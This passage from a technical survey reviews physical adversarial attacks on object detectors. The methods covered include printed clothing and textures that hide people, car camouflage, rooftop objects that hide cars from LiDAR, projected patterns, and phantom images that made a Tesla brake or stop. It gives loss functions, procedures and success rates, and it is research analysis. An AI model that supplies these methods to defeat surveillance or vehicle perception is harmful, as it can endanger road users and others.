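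The figures for PGD are not very surprising, because PGD takes steps of fixed size down the gradient and the predictor estimates the distance in nearly the same direction. That distance should therefore predict the number of steps. TOG is a harder test, on which the predictor is useful but far from exact. Xu and colleagues do not compare it with simpler predictors, such as the detector's original confidence or the person's size in the image. They also do not test whether it can identify the people whom a printed patch will fail to hide. That is a different problem, because the patch is the same for everyone and covers only part of the body.

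An attacker can use the predictor to spend less computing time on easy images and more on hard ones. On BDD100K, this saved an average of 11.4 steps per image for PGD and 2.4 for TOG at the same success rate. On EventPed, it saved a little over two steps for both attacks.

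## Clothing and car surfaces seen from every side

A printed card hides a person only while it stays flat, faces the camera and has nothing in front of it. Clothes rarely meet those conditions, because fabric folds, the wearer turns, and an arm or a bag covers part of the print. In the poster tests described earlier, one hand over Thys and colleagues' pattern almost always defeated it. Cars do not fold, but a sticker on one door can't be seen from the other side. Researchers have therefore covered more of the object with the pattern and simulated more of the ways its appearance changes between the printer and the camera.

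### From image files to sweatshirts

Wu and colleagues tested their patterns in image files, on posters and on clothes. For a patch $P$, they minimised

$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\, 0\}^2$$

The average is taken over photographs $I$ and random transformations $\theta$. $S_i$ is the score of candidate box $i$, where a positive score means an object and a negative one means none. For Faster R-CNN, this score is the first-stage objectness, and for YOLO it is the strength of the "person" class.

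A candidate with a score of 2 adds 9 to the loss, one with a score of 0 adds 1, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. Every candidate above −1 therefore affects the pattern at once, whereas a loss based on the maximum score depends on one candidate at a time. The cut-off saves effort on boxes that the detector would discard anyway, but it assumes a particular detection threshold. If a sigmoid function converts the scores to probabilities, −1 corresponds to 0.27, so the optimiser stops lowering the scores of some boxes that a detector with a threshold of 0.1 would still report.

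To attack several detectors, Wu and colleagues added up this loss over all of them. A patch optimised on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained Faster R-CNN together reduced YOLOv3's average precision (AP) to 29.8%, but the patch optimised on YOLOv2 alone reduced it further, to 18.1%. Of eight detectors, this ensemble patch did better only on the retrained Faster R-CNN. On two other collections of photographs, however, ensemble patches were the most effective.

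A patch made to hide people also hid other objects. It cut the average precision (AP) for televisions from 75.4% to 12.4%, while a grey patch cut it only to 61.8%. For aeroplanes, the patch cut AP from 77.5% to 2.0%, but the grey patch cut it to 3.0%, so almost all of that drop came from covering the aeroplane.

For the poster test, Wu and colleagues took 630 photographs at 15 locations, with ten posters at two heights and two distances, plus controls without a poster. The YOLOv2 patch lowered AP the most, as it had in digital images, but the patches were weaker when printed. The same patch held upside down, used as a control, worked poorly despite having identical colours and shapes, so the attack depends on the exact pattern.

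To find out why the patches became less effective, Wu and colleagues dressed printed photographs of people in small paper patches and photographed these "paper dolls". The patches worked only slightly better on the dolls than on full-size posters, although a doll has no moving body. They concluded that most of the loss happens in the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing. The dolls were also printed, so the test does not fully separate the camera's effect from that of the ink.

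On clothes, folds also distorted the patterns. In 360 photographs of the front and back of a person, with and without various printed garments, sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern prevented YOLOv2 from drawing any box on the wearer about half the time. They worked poorly against other detectors. Wu and colleagues counted a box over less than half of the person as only a partial success. AP fell more sharply than the success rate suggests, because the detector often drew several boxes around parts of the wearer. Such boxes lower AP, but a surveillance system would still raise an alarm.

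### Modelling the folds in a T-shirt

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, put the folds into the optimisation. They described them with a *thin plate spline*, a formula for bending a flat sheet smoothly so that chosen control points land in chosen places. A point $p$ with coordinates $(\phi, \psi)$ moves along each axis by

$$\Delta(p) = a_0 + a_1\phi + a_2\psi + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\lVert \hat{p}_i - p \rVert), \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

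where $\hat{p}_i$ are the control points. The first three terms shift, stretch or shear the whole sheet, and each remaining term bends it around one control point. Xu and colleagues measured real folds to find the coefficients.

1. They filmed 40 short videos of people moving about in a T-shirt printed with a chequerboard.
2. A program located the corners of the squares, up to 128 in each frame.
3. The program lined up two frames, matched their corners, and solved for the coefficients that carry one set of corners to the other.
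4. During the optimisation, the pattern went through these deformations as well as the usual random changes of size, light and blur.

The attack replaced the non-printability score with a colour model fitted to measurements of 960 colours before and after printing on a shirt. Its loss was the highest "person" score among boxes that overlap the wearer. The table gives success rates with and without the model of folds.

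| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, worn | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Xu and colleagues, without folds | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Xu and colleagues, with folds | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The high detection threshold of 0.7 favours the attacker, but both detectors still found over 97% of people in normal clothes, so ordinary misses explain very little of the result.

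Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines, but these made their patches less effective, even in digital images, which they attributed to the harder optimisation. They simulated random crumpling, whereas Xu and colleagues used folds recorded from a worn shirt. This difference may matter because random crumpling can require the pattern to work in shapes that cloth on a body never takes.

A smoother pattern printed better. Strengthening the total variation penalty, which smooths the pattern, lowered the T-shirt's success rate from 82% to 74% in digital tests but raised it from 51% to 57% when the shirt was worn. The T-shirt worked well up to 4 metres away and 20 degrees to the side, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30 degrees. It hid a running person in 63% of frames but a sitting one in only 32%, because sitting hides part of the print.

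Patterns made for one detector succeeded against the other in only 10% to 13% of digital frames, so Xu and colleagues also optimised against both together:

$$\min_{\delta}\, \max_{w}\; \sum_i w_i \phi_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \Big\lVert w - \frac{\mathbf{1}}{N} \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, g(\delta)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the loss on detector $i$, $N$ is the number of detectors, $g$ is total variation, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The inner maximisation gives more weight to the detector that the pattern fools less. With losses of 0.6 and 0.2 and $\gamma = 1$, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. AdvAD's rule, described in the previous section, does the opposite. Compared with plain averaging, the inner maximisation raised the digital success rate on Faster R-CNN from 32% to 47% and lowered it on YOLOv2 from 60% to 53%.

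### Textures that work wherever the cloth is cut

A T-shirt with a pattern only on the chest can't hide its wearer from a camera behind them. Repeating the pattern all over the cloth makes some of it visible from every side, but a camera then usually captures parts of adjacent copies instead of one whole copy. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, measured this effect in digital images. Thys and colleagues' patch reduced YOLOv2's AP to 35.2%, but pieces cut at random from a tiling of the patch reduced it only to 82.7%, compared with 96.3% for random colours.

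The AdvTexture pattern avoids the problem because the optimiser treats every position in it equally. In the simplest version, the program stores a square tile of 300 by 300 pixels and cuts a random 150-by-150 piece from it at every step. A piece that starts at column 250 takes columns 250 to 299, then wraps around to columns 0 to 99. The optimiser therefore trains the seams as thoroughly as the middle, and a printer can repeat the tile indefinitely.

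This alone gave an AP of 66.4%. The full method first trains a neural network to generate effective patches and then optimises a small repeating tile of that network's input instead of the pixels. It gave an AP of 36.2% on randomly cut pieces, almost as effective as the older patch shown whole.

Hu and colleagues had a tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people turned slowly in a circle 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each garment. The attack succeeded if no box above the confidence threshold had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5 with the person. The researchers averaged the success rate over nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, so that the result would not depend on a single one.

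By this measure, the T-shirt succeeded in 74.3% of cases against YOLOv2, compared with 8.7% for a texture of random colours. Success depended heavily on the size of the garment, with rates of 89.3% for the dress, 77.1% for the T-shirt and 28.7% for the skirt in a comparison of the three. It was close to 100% from the front and back but lower from the side, where less cloth is visible. Over a full turn, the T-shirt's rate fell from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres.

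Hu and colleagues also report 70.1% against YOLOv3, but only after halving the size of the video frames, which an attacker could not do to a victim's video. Most boxes in the training photographs came from YOLOv3's branch for medium-sized objects, so the texture may have been optimized to attack that branch, and the people in the full-size videos were too large for it.

Textures made for Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv2 in 61.7% of cases, but textures made for YOLOv2 never hid anyone from Faster R-CNN. Zhao and colleagues' stop-sign patterns also transferred better from Faster R-CNN, while Wu and colleagues' digital patches transferred better from YOLO. Architecture alone evidently doesn't determine which detector is best to optimise on.

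A later clothing method, *AdvTiles* (2026), also builds the texture from small pieces. It arranges learnable tiles instead of optimising the whole surface, so that the texture still looks like ordinary camouflage.

### Wrapping a texture round a moving body

Repeating a pattern across the cloth ensures that some effective piece faces the camera, but that piece can still change shape when the wearer crouches or raises an arm. Simulating these changes requires a model of the whole body. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) uses a *UV map*, which flattens the body's surface into an image, like a tailor's pattern. Each point on the body has a fixed position in the image, given by a body part and two coordinates, $u$ and $v$. The flat image therefore stays the same when the body moves.

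The program learns the shape and movement of the target person's body from a short video. It does this with a neural radiance field, a network that can render a scene from new viewpoints.

1. The program draws a random pose, camera position, light and background. The poses come from a distribution fitted to the video and to a public collection of poses, so they include movements the person never made on film.
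2. The body model renders the addresses visible in that view, one for each camera pixel.
3. The program looks up each address in the clothing texture, which repeats one adversarial patch, and pastes the coloured figure onto the background.
4. The detector processes the picture, and the gradient flows back through the lookup to the patch.

The gradient does not have to pass through the body model, which makes each change of clothes quick to render. To produce the patch, Li and colleagues optimise the starting noise of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The loss is the confidence of a single box, the one that best fits the person:

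$$L_{\text{det}} = \text{Conf}_{i^*}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i\, \text{IoU}(b^*, b_i)$$

where $b^*$ is the person's true box. This makes sense only for boxes that survive non-maximum suppression (NMS). Before NMS, the best-fitting box might have a confidence of 0.1 while a slightly looser one has 0.7, and the loss would be low although the detector still reports the person.

Li and colleagues tested the textures digitally on 1,000 new poses, against Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN. They varied the IoU that a box needs to count as a detection. They mainly compared their textures with those of AdvCaT, a 2023 method. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes AdvCaT as also rendering clothing in 3D, but on a body that does not move.

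| Texture | Success if a detection needs IoU 0.5 | Success if it needs only IoU 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture | 17.9% | 1.5% |
| AdvCaT | 28.5% | 24.4% |
| UV-Attack | 92.8% | 85.7% |

In nearly all of AdvTexture's successes here, the detector reported a person but with a badly fitting box. The older textures were also disadvantaged because Li and colleagues trained them on a single pose. With a fixed pose and an IoU threshold of 0.1 for detections, AdvCaT succeeded in 97.2% of cases and UV-Attack in 98.4%, so almost all of UV-Attack's advantage over AdvCaT comes from training on many poses. AdvTexture still reached only 22.5%, whereas Hu and colleagues had measured 93.0% for real clothes against Faster R-CNN. The stricter IoU threshold may explain some of that gap, but the reproduction may also be weaker than the original.

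For the physical test, Li and colleagues printed the texture on long-sleeved tops and trousers. At a confidence threshold of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.5, the attack succeeded in 82% of frames against the detector it was made for, 78% against Mask R-CNN and 65% against Deformable DETR. The paper's introduction gives 85%, and a separate test in six places, from 1 to 5 metres away, gives 92% to 98%. The paper does not explain these differences and gives no physical-test figure for ordinary clothes. In a digital comparison, covering more of the body raised the success rate from 23.3% with the torso alone to 84.4% with the arms and thighs as well. *VFACamou* (2026) applies the same combination of body mapping and image generation to clothes seen from drones.

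### From a car's paint to a confidence score

A car is easier to model than a person because it keeps its shape. The attacker needs a 3D mesh $M$ of the car, a flat texture $T$ for its paint, and a renderer $R$ that draws the painted car from camera position $\varphi$. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes the usual chain. The renderer works out which point of the texture each camera pixel shows, reads off the colour there, and lays the finished car over a photograph $B$ of a real background. With $m$ for the car's outline, the picture is

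$$I = m \odot R(M, T, \varphi) + (1 - m) \odot B$$

The detector $f$ then produces a confidence, and the loss $J$ averages it over many camera positions. To improve the paint, the optimiser needs

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T} = \mathbb{E}_{\varphi, B}\left[\frac{\partial J(f(I))}{\partial I} \cdot \frac{\partial I}{\partial T}\right]$$

The gradient for the paint is the product of how the loss changes with each pixel, which comes from the detector, and how each pixel changes with the paint, which must come from the renderer. If a pixel takes 70% of its colour from one point of the texture and 30% from another, those points receive 70% and 30% of its gradient. A point on the left door receives gradients only from views that show the left side, so averaging over views produces one paint job for the whole car.

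An ordinary game engine outputs only the picture, without the gradient that shows how the picture changes with the texture. Without that gradient, the attacker would have to change each colour value separately and render the car again. A texture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, so a single update to the texture would take 270,000 renderings. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, describe two early workarounds. One group trained a neural network to imitate the renderer, and another searched for patterns with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best of many random attempts. Later groups switched to renderers that provide this gradient.

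### Painted cars, real and toy

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, painted patterns on cars without such a renderer. They optimised a flat pattern under random cropping, resizing and changes of perspective, and used rendered 3D scenes only to test it on virtual people. Their loss attacks all parts of Faster R-CNN:

$$L = L_{\text{rpn}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reg}} + L_{\text{tv}}$$

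The first of the loss's four terms lowers the objectness of the first-stage proposals and distorts their boxes. The second makes the classifier choose a wrong label, the third shifts the final boxes out of place, and the fourth, total variation, keeps the pattern smooth. The optimiser uses only the first and fourth terms for the first 100 rounds, so that fewer good proposals remain when it starts to attack the classifier. A further constraint keeps the pattern close to a natural picture, such as a photograph of a dog.

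On standing virtual people, the pattern reduced correct detections from 98% to 7%, while natural pictures in the same places reduced them only to 96%. The rate was 18% when Huang and colleagues attacked only the detector's classifier, and 66% when they kept the full loss but did not simulate the cloth stretching. Simulating the stretching therefore mattered far more than attacking parts of the detector beyond the classifier.

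They then put patterns on a Volvo and a Volkswagen, leaving the windows, lights and tyres clear, and photographed them from 8 to 12 metres away at up to 45 degrees to either side. Faster R-CNN labelled the cars correctly in 29 of 120 photographs (24%) and 26% of video frames, compared with 100% for the unpainted cars. The published examples show the detector labelling the painted cars as birds, so the failures include both wrong labels and missing boxes.

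R-PGA, by Lou and colleagues, is among the strongest current methods. It replaces the hand-built mesh with a reconstruction from photographs, made of many small, blurred ellipsoids called Gaussians. Normally, each ellipsoid can show a different colour from each direction, because the reconstruction stores light and paint together. An optimiser could then give the same spot on the car one pattern from the left and another from the right, which real paint cannot do. R-PGA therefore separates the paint's own colour from the light that falls on it, and changes only the colour. The separation also makes it possible to render the car in different lighting. As in UV-Attack, the loss is the confidence of the best-fitting box.

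Lou and colleagues found that several camouflages optimised for the average view fail at similar angles, so some views of a car are harder to attack than others. Their program divides the range of distances, angles and lighting into bins, keeps a running difficulty score $s_i$ for each, and draws the next view with probability

$$P(c_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

All scores start at 10, so the program first visits the bins it has not yet tried. Lou and colleagues set $\tau = 1$, so if the loss for one view lies between 0 and 1, as a confidence does, the program then chooses the hardest view at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest. They prove that this sampling minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, but with weights this even, the result is closer to an average than to a true worst case. The sampling still helped the attack, lowering average AP in the digital tests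 from 9.7% to 6.8%.

Those tests used 4,320 simulated images per method, from every side and from ground level to directly overhead. The average AP of six detectors fell from 61.3% for the unpainted car to 6.8% for the painted one, although Lou and colleagues had optimised the paint only on YOLOv3. The paint had much less effect on two larger and more recent detectors, lowering the AP of DINO from 89.9% to 74.2% and that of GLIP from 93.9% to 67.5%.

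For the physical test, Lou and colleagues put printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi. They took about 1,200 photographs for each method from 20 to 50 centimetres away, which corresponds to 5 to 12 metres for a full-size car.

| Surface of the model car | AP of YOLOv3 (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 91.3 |
| DTA (2022) | 83.3 |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025) | 34.5 |
| ACTIVE (2023) | 32.8 |
| R-PGA (2026) | 28.4 |

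The result for DTA, an older camouflage, suggests that covering the toy with stickers does little by itself. Lou and colleagues call RAUCA-E2E the best competitor and report a 6.1-point advantage over it, but ACTIVE is stronger in their table, which reduces the advantage to 4.4 points. Progress since 2023 therefore looks much smaller on the toy than in simulation, where YOLOv3's AP was 19.3% against ACTIVE and 2.3% against R-PGA. A toy also lacks the reflections, dirt and scale of a real car, so this test is weaker evidence than the 2019 test on two cars, even though the method is more advanced.

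*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the renderer's fidelity largely determines how well such an attack can work. Many driving systems combine several cameras into one 3D picture of the road, but existing renderers placed the painted car at the centre of a single image. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) therefore redesigned the renderer to calculate the position of each camera on the observing car relative to the painted one and render all the views together.

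### Shape instead of colour

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and measures how long they take to return. It uses these times to produce a cloud of points in space. The detectors discussed here use only the positions of the points, so an attacker has to change an object's shape rather than its paint.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a 3D-printed object designed to avoid detection. The LiDAR module of Baidu's Apollo driving system missed it in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car. The module also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames.

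In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed an object that hides the car beneath it from LiDAR detectors. They chose the roof because people already carry furniture and canoes there, and because other vehicles rarely block the view of it. Their program works on recorded LiDAR scans.

1. It fits a 3D model of a car to the points of a real one and finds the centre of the roof.
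2. It places a mesh there, initially a sphere.
3. It calculates where the laser beams would hit the mesh and adds those points to the scan.
4. It runs the detector and moves the corners of the mesh to lower the loss, within a fixed size limit.

The third step plays the part of the renderer. The point where a beam meets a flat triangle is a simple function of the triangle's corners, so it can pass gradients. The loss is

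$$L_{\text{adv}} = \sum_{(y, s)} -\text{IoU}(y^*, y)\, \log(1 - s)$$

where $y^*$ is the car's true box. The sum runs over every candidate box $y$ whose confidence $s$ and IoU with the true box both exceed 0.1. A box with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 contributes 1.84, and one with a confidence of 0.5 and an IoU of 0.3 contributes 0.21. The optimiser therefore concentrates on confident, well-placed boxes but does not ignore the rest. A second term keeps the surface smooth by penalising corners that stick out from their neighbours.

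Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, report that a version of this loss stops working in the second stage of two-stage detectors, where scores are close to 1. They replace the logarithm with the score itself. Their explanation is incomplete, because near 1 the gradient of the score with respect to the detector's raw output approaches zero, but the gradient of the logarithmic loss does not. The cause may be numerical, since the logarithm becomes infinite when the computer rounds a score to exactly 1.

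Tu and colleagues tested the object on KITTI, a public set of driving scans, and hid cars with a success rate of about 80% at an IoU of 0.7. A random object on the roof reduced detection only slightly. An IoU of 0.7 is a strict standard for the detector, so the attack can count as a success even when the detector has found the car. For a car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, shifting a box of the right size 32 centimetres to one side lowers the IoU to 0.7.

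One of the target detectors, PIXOR, converts the points to a grid of filled and empty cells, which blocks the gradient. Tu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm for such detectors. The success rate against PIXOR was 77.3%, close to the 80.9% against a version that passes gradients. Searching without gradients is more practical here than for paint, because a mesh like the one Cheng and colleagues use has only 162 corners, or 486 coordinates.

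The object transferred poorly to other detectors. The version made for PIXOR had a success rate of 20.1% on PointRCNN and 8.2% on PointPillar, which represent the points differently. The rate fell to 53.9% even on a second copy of PIXOR that differed only in its random starting weights.

All these figures come from simulated points added to real scans. Cheng and colleagues later 3D-printed an object of this kind, put it on a small car, and showed that it worked against a physical LiDAR system. They left such tests out of their formal evaluation because these tests were expensive and had no standard set-up.

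## Projected light and generated images that create detections

Printed patterns, painted cars and rooftop objects stay in place until somebody removes them, so they affect every car that passes. An attacker with a projector can switch a pattern on for one car, then turn it off and leave nothing behind. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2020) used an office projector to hide a real stop sign this way. Other researchers have used images that need little or no optimisation to make detectors report objects that aren't there. Some of these images look so much like real objects that it is debatable whether the detector has made a mistake.

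### Modelling the projector, the sign and the camera

The colour a camera records from a projection depends on the sign's paint, the surrounding light, the projector's strength and distance, and the camera's exposure. Red paint reflects little blue or green, so most light projected onto the red part of a stop sign comes back as a shade of red. A non-printability score cannot represent these effects, because it uses one fixed list of achievable colours.

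Lovisotto and colleagues measured the combined effect instead of modelling each cause.

1. They filmed the sign with the projector off and took the median of ten frames to remove sensor noise.
2. They projected 27 plain colours onto it in turn, with ten blank frames in between so that the camera could readjust.
3. For each pairing of a colour on the sign with a projected colour, they averaged the colour that the camera recorded.
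4. They trained a small neural network, $\mathcal{P}$, to predict the recorded colour from the other two.

The network's error was below 1% per colour channel. Like the renderer for painted cars, it passes the gradient back, here from the recorded sign to the projected image. If raising the projected blue by 0.10 raises the recorded blue by 0.06 on the white lettering and by 0.01 on the red paint, then, other things being equal, the gradient for blue light is six times as large on the lettering.

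The full objective is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{t,\,m}\big[J(f(t + m \cdot \mathcal{P}(x, w)))\big] + \lambda \lVert \mathcal{P}(x, w) - x \rVert_p + \text{TV}(w), \qquad J = \sum_{b} p_b(\text{stop sign})$$

where $x$ is the sign, $w$ is the projected image, $t$ is a photograph of a road, and $m$ scales, tilts and places the sign in it. The second term limits the visible change, and the third is total variation. The detection loss $J$ adds up the stop-sign scores of all boxes $b$. A hundred boxes with a score of 0.02 therefore add more to the loss than one box with a score of 0.9, although the detector would discard all hundred.

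The projection is a 25 by 25 grid of cells, each a single colour, which lets one pattern work at several distances. The program put the sign on a pole beside a road, as Zhao and colleagues had done. It also varied the sign's size, brightness and angle.

### Why daylight defeats the projector

For the main test, Lovisotto and colleagues stood the projector 2 metres from a stop sign in a lecture theatre. It could add about 800 lux of white light to the sign's surface (lux measures the light falling on an area). They filmed with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side, and counted the frames in which each detector missed the sign. Each success rate comes from at least 3,500 frames.

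| Surrounding light | Projector's maximum, relative to it | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 times | 100% | 97.1% |
| 180 lux | 4.4 times | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 times | 96.5% | 14.0% |
| 440 lux | 1.8 times | 49.5% | 3.3% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 times | 17.8% | 0.4% |

The detection thresholds, 0.4 for YOLOv3 and 0.6 for Mask R-CNN, do not explain Mask R-CNN's greater resistance, because they made the attack on it easier.

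Both detectors generally found the sign with the projector off, but that control does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of shining a bright light on the sign. In transfer tests at 180 lux, patterns optimised for two traffic-sign classifiers hid the sign from YOLOv3 in only 12% and 9% of frames, so most of the 99.9% must come from the particular pattern. The evidence that the particular pattern matters is weaker for Google's commercial image-recognition service, which missed the sign at 120 lux in every sampled frame with YOLOv3's pattern, but also in 72% and 77% of frames with the classifiers' patterns.

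A projector can only add light. On a sunny day, about 18,000 lux falls on the sign, so the projector's 800 lux changes its appearance by 4% at most. To match the ratio in the first row of the table, the projector would have to put 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times what it could deliver. The camera also shortens its exposure as the scene brightens, from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux, so it collects less of the projected light.

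The simulation did not predict how fast the attack would fail. At 600 lux, the optimiser finished with a total loss of 1.80 on YOLOv3 for a batch of 20 images. So at most four of those images could contain a box scoring above 0.4, which implies a success rate of at least 80% in simulation, compared with 17.8% when filmed. Perhaps the pattern relied on colour differences too small to show up on film.

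Lovisotto and colleagues suggest attacking near sunrise or sunset, or on dark overcast days. They tested the attack on a private road shortly before sunset, at 120 lux, with the projector again 2 metres from the sign. A car approached at 10 to 15 km/h with its headlights on, and they filmed the sign from 18 metres away down to about 7 metres. Patterns optimised for the lecture theatre hid the sign from both detectors in over 77% of frames. But a clear sunset gives about 400 lux, and at 440 lux indoors the attack on Mask R-CNN almost never worked.

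Screens can also display changing patterns. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues fixed flat screens to a car and switched the patterns by hand to suit the camera's position. YOLOv2 failed to detect a car in up to 90% of frames.

### Optimising with the projector running

The system in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) does not use a colour model. It projects the current pattern onto the object, photographs the result, uses an existing patch attack to update the pattern, and repeats. The loop does not compute the derivative of the photograph with respect to the projected image. The update presumably works because making a projected pixel redder usually makes it redder in the photograph too.

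They compared the projected patterns with printed patches that they had optimised digitally. The targets were small, including a toy car and a stop sign 30 centimetres across, and the camera was at most 1.5 metres away. The table gives YOLOv3's confidence in each object, and the last column gives the higher of the scores from the camera's two lenses.

| Object | Printed patch, one lens | Projected pattern, one lens | Projected pattern, two lenses |
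|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

The projection hides all four objects with one lens and a detection threshold of 0.4, but only the stop sign with two lenses, even though the lenses sit side by side. On three other detectors, projections onto the plant lowered the confidence to between 0.41 and 0.56, so they would still detect it at that threshold.

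In 81 further runs on the toy car, the projection typically reduced confidence by under 1% at half a metre and by 77% at 1.5 metres. Beyond that distance, YOLOv3 did not detect the car even without a projection, so the attack worked best where the detector was already close to failing. Biton and colleagues describe their method as robust to surrounding light, but they varied the light only between 100 and 400 lux. They also demonstrated the method outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign.

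### Pictures that a car treats as real

An attacker can create a false object by projecting a picture of one. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) call such a picture a *phantom*, an image without depth that a driver-assistance system detects as a real object. They used no optimisation and needed no access to the detector.

In one test described in *Protecting Autonomous Cars from Phantom Attacks*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2023) projected an image of a person onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it with the cruise control set to 18 miles an hour. The car braked by itself, slowing to 14. It also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but there was no solid object for them to detect. The researchers suspect that Tesla had chosen to trust the camera alone in such cases, for safety.

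They then measured how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected. They put a white screen 2 metres in front of the car and projected stop signs onto it for between one and 24 frames, at 24 frames a second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. For the final test, they inserted a stop sign for half a second into one corner of a fast-food advertisement and played it on a 42-inch television in the road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard. The Tesla, on autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The article does not give the number of runs for either driving test, so the results show that the attacks can work but not how often.

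Phantoms also produced false notifications from the Mobileye 630, a device that warns drivers of hazards and reads road signs. Nassi and colleagues attribute all these errors to the way developers train detectors on real objects but never train them to reject pictures of those objects.

### Logos that a detector reads as road signs

Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan, in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, wanted objects that people would see as something ordinary. They used a generative adversarial network trained to draw company logos. It turns a list of random numbers, $z$, into a logo. The attack does use the detector's gradients, but it adjusts $z$ instead of the pixels, so the result remains something the network can draw. With $c$ for a category of road sign and $B_i$ for the detector's candidate regions, it minimises

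$$-\sum_i \log \Pr[d(B_i) = c] + \kappa\left(\log\frac{1}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $z$. The second term is zero when they are 0 and 1, as in the generator's training, and it grows as they drift away. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, it is 0.81. Without it, the logos looked visibly artificial.

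The first term raises the score of every region, although one detection would be enough. Zhao and colleagues had calculated which prediction to raise in their appearing attack. Kotuliak and colleagues think summing over the regions is useful because the detector may report several signs in one logo.

Within 2,000 steps, the search found a suitable logo in 67% and 76% of attempts on two versions of Faster R-CNN, but in only 5% of attempts on SSD. The researchers printed nine logos, each 20 centimetres square, and photographed them from six positions about 4 to 5 metres away. The Faster R-CNN detectors often detected a road sign with 99% confidence, even in logos made for the other version. Two ordinary logos used as controls never produced a detection.

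The paper's formal definition of a false positive requires a human observer to see a natural object outside the detector's classes, but the researchers did not ask any observers what they saw. Some of the road signs are simple coloured discs and triangles, so a person could conceivably mistake a logo for one at a distance.

### Stop signs that people do not recognise

Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, surveyed people as well as testing detectors. They used text-to-image generators instead of optimisation to make their images. The prompts kept the words "stop sign" but changed the shape, colour, text or surface pattern, as in "blue stop sign with 'hello' on it". They generated 50 images for each combination and ran five detectors on them at a threshold of 0.5.

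They then showed some of the images to 82 people and asked whether each contained a stop sign. The table gives the results for DeepFloyd IF, the generator whose images most often produced detections.

| Image | Detected, average of five detectors | People who saw a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | not reported | 65% |
| Plain "stop sign" prompt | 98% | 56% |
| Shape changed | 66% | 19% |
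| Colour changed | 88% | 11% |
| Text changed | 88% | 7% |
| Pattern changed | 82% | 25% |
| All four changed | 32% | 8% |

Sato and colleagues emphasise the row for changed text, where detectors found a stop sign in 88% of images and 93% of people did not. The two figures describe different sets of images. The detectors processed all 50, while people saw three, which the researchers had chosen from images that fooled at least one detector. Only 65% of people recognised a stop sign in the real photographs, so some "no" answers to altered images may reflect inattention or a strict reading of the question.

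The detectors included in the average also differed widely. With all four features changed, YOLOv3 detected a stop sign in 60% of DeepFloyd's images, while YOLOv5 detected none.

The researchers attribute this to the generators reproducing *non-robust features*, patterns that help a network predict the label but mean nothing to people. To test this, they trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images processed to remove such features. Both recognised 93% of the stop signs from the plain prompt. When all four features had changed, the ordinary classifier still labelled 78% of the images as stop signs, and the other labelled 61%. Non-robust features may therefore explain part of the effect, but most of it remained without them. A simpler contributing cause is that the stop sign is the only road sign among the 80 classes in the training data, so a classifier has no better label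 for a blue square sign. Sato and colleagues did not test photographs of other real signs to see how often a detector mistakes any sign for a stop sign.

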